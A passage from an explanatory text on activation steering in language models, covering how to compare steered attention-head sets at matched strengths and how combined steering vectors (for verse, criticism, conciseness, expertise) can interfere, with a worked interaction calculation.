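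To find out whether intervening on fewer heads reduces side effects, a researcher would have to compare sets of heads at strengths that steer equally well. The sets could be the top 5% of heads by GCM, several random 5% selections, and all heads. The researcher would test each set over its own range of strengths, including values below 1, to find the strength that produces verse in, say, 80% of responses to new prompts, and then compare the harm at those strengths. Besides MMLU, the tests for harm should include perplexity on ordinary text, the quality of written answers to unrelated questions, and some of the behaviours from Ong and colleagues' list.

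If steering GCM's heads did less harm than steering all heads when both reached 80% success, that would support steering fewer heads. If it also did less harm than steering the random selections, the choice of heads would matter as well as their number. Some random selections might never reach 80%, which would also be a reason to choose heads carefully.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for layers. Its method steers several layers at once, using directions from sparse autoencoders. When CircuitSteer and contrastive activation addition each steered four layers on a toxicity task, they had similar effects, but perplexity was about seven times higher with contrastive activation addition. The researchers then applied contrastive activation addition at the same layers as CircuitSteer and tried the full range of strengths. Its best result on toxicity was then better than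 CircuitSteer's. On sycophancy, however, every strength they tried made the text unacceptably bad, while CircuitSteer reduced the behaviour and kept the text fluent. A comparison at one strength or on one task could have favoured either method.

In the same paper, strong steering at several layers only slightly reduced scores on MMLU and on GSM8K's maths problems, so steering in more places does not always do serious damage to a model's other abilities.

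### Steering several behaviours at once

*ORBIT* (2026) explains why adding two behaviours' vectors, the obvious way to steer towards both, is unstable. At one layer, the vectors for concise and expert writing had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so they partly cancel. If both have length 1, their sum pushes only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each direction. The vectors for casual and empathetic writing had a similarity of 0.46, so at the same length their sum pushes 1.46 along each.

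Differences in the vectors' lengths make the problem worse. If the concise vector has length 3 and the expert vector has length 1, the combined push along the expert direction is 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, so the sum moves the model away from expert writing. Rescaling the vectors or making them perpendicular fixes the arithmetic, but the behaviours may still interfere with each other. Ong and colleagues' results show that the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to how they affect behaviour, and they cite earlier research in which perpendicular personality vectors still interfered.

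Steering by adding vectors assumes that increasing a vector's strength gives more of the same concept, and that the sum of two vectors gives both concepts together. Neither assumption held for Hewitt's trained vectors. One switched between four tasks as its strength changed, and two others had an unrelated effect when added together.

An invented neuron shows how this is possible. Let x and y be the amounts of two steering vectors, and suppose a neuron in a later layer computes

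max(0, x + y − 1.5)

If one of x and y is 1 and the other is 0, the neuron stays at 0. If both are 1, it becomes 0.5 and can trigger something that neither vector triggers alone. The neuron also responds to x alone once x exceeds 1.5, so steering more strongly can produce a different kind of effect. A network has thousands of such neurons per layer, so steering could have many unexpected effects.

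Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent to make suitable responses likely, with a penalty for other changes to the model's output. One objection is that these vectors are unnatural and that averaging activations would never produce them. Hewitt replies that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better. This is a fair challenge to treating the difference in means as special, but the experiments show only that such vectors exist, not that they are common.

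Ong and colleagues' data suggest that ordinary vectors behave more predictably, at least at moderate strengths. A straight line fitted most of their results well, and a curve fitted only slightly better. But they steered one behaviour at a time and chose strengths that kept the text coherent. A modest change in strength can still have a drastic effect, as it did when all of Qwen's heads were steered towards refusal in the GCM experiments.

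A combination of vectors needs its own test at the strengths that will be used. The number of tests grows quickly, since three behaviours with four strengths each give 64 settings. Adding up the rows of Ong and colleagues' table could help narrow these down. If steering towards empathy and towards analogies each makes answers more elaborate, the two together will probably make them more elaborate still. But adding rows can't predict interactions like the one between Hewitt's two vectors.

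Steering separate heads for each behaviour may reduce such interference, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues hope, but can't rule it out, because the heads' outputs still add up in the residual stream and later layers take the total as input.

A request for a critique of a haiku, written in verse, would make a good test. Verse may push the model towards short answers and criticism towards longer ones, so the two could conflict even if they use different heads. The researcher would generate responses with no steering, with each vector alone and with both, and score every response for verse and for criticism. The interaction is then

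score with both − score with verse only − score with criticism only + score with neither

Suppose the average criticism score is 3.0 with both vectors, 1.8 with only the verse vector, 4.0 with only the criticism vector and 2.0 with neither. The interaction is 3.0 − 1.8 − 4.0 + 2.0 = −0.8, so the score with both vectors is 0.8 points lower than it would be if their separate effects added up. Running the test once with separate heads for each behaviour and once with all heads, at equal fluency, would show whether selecting heads reduces the conflict.
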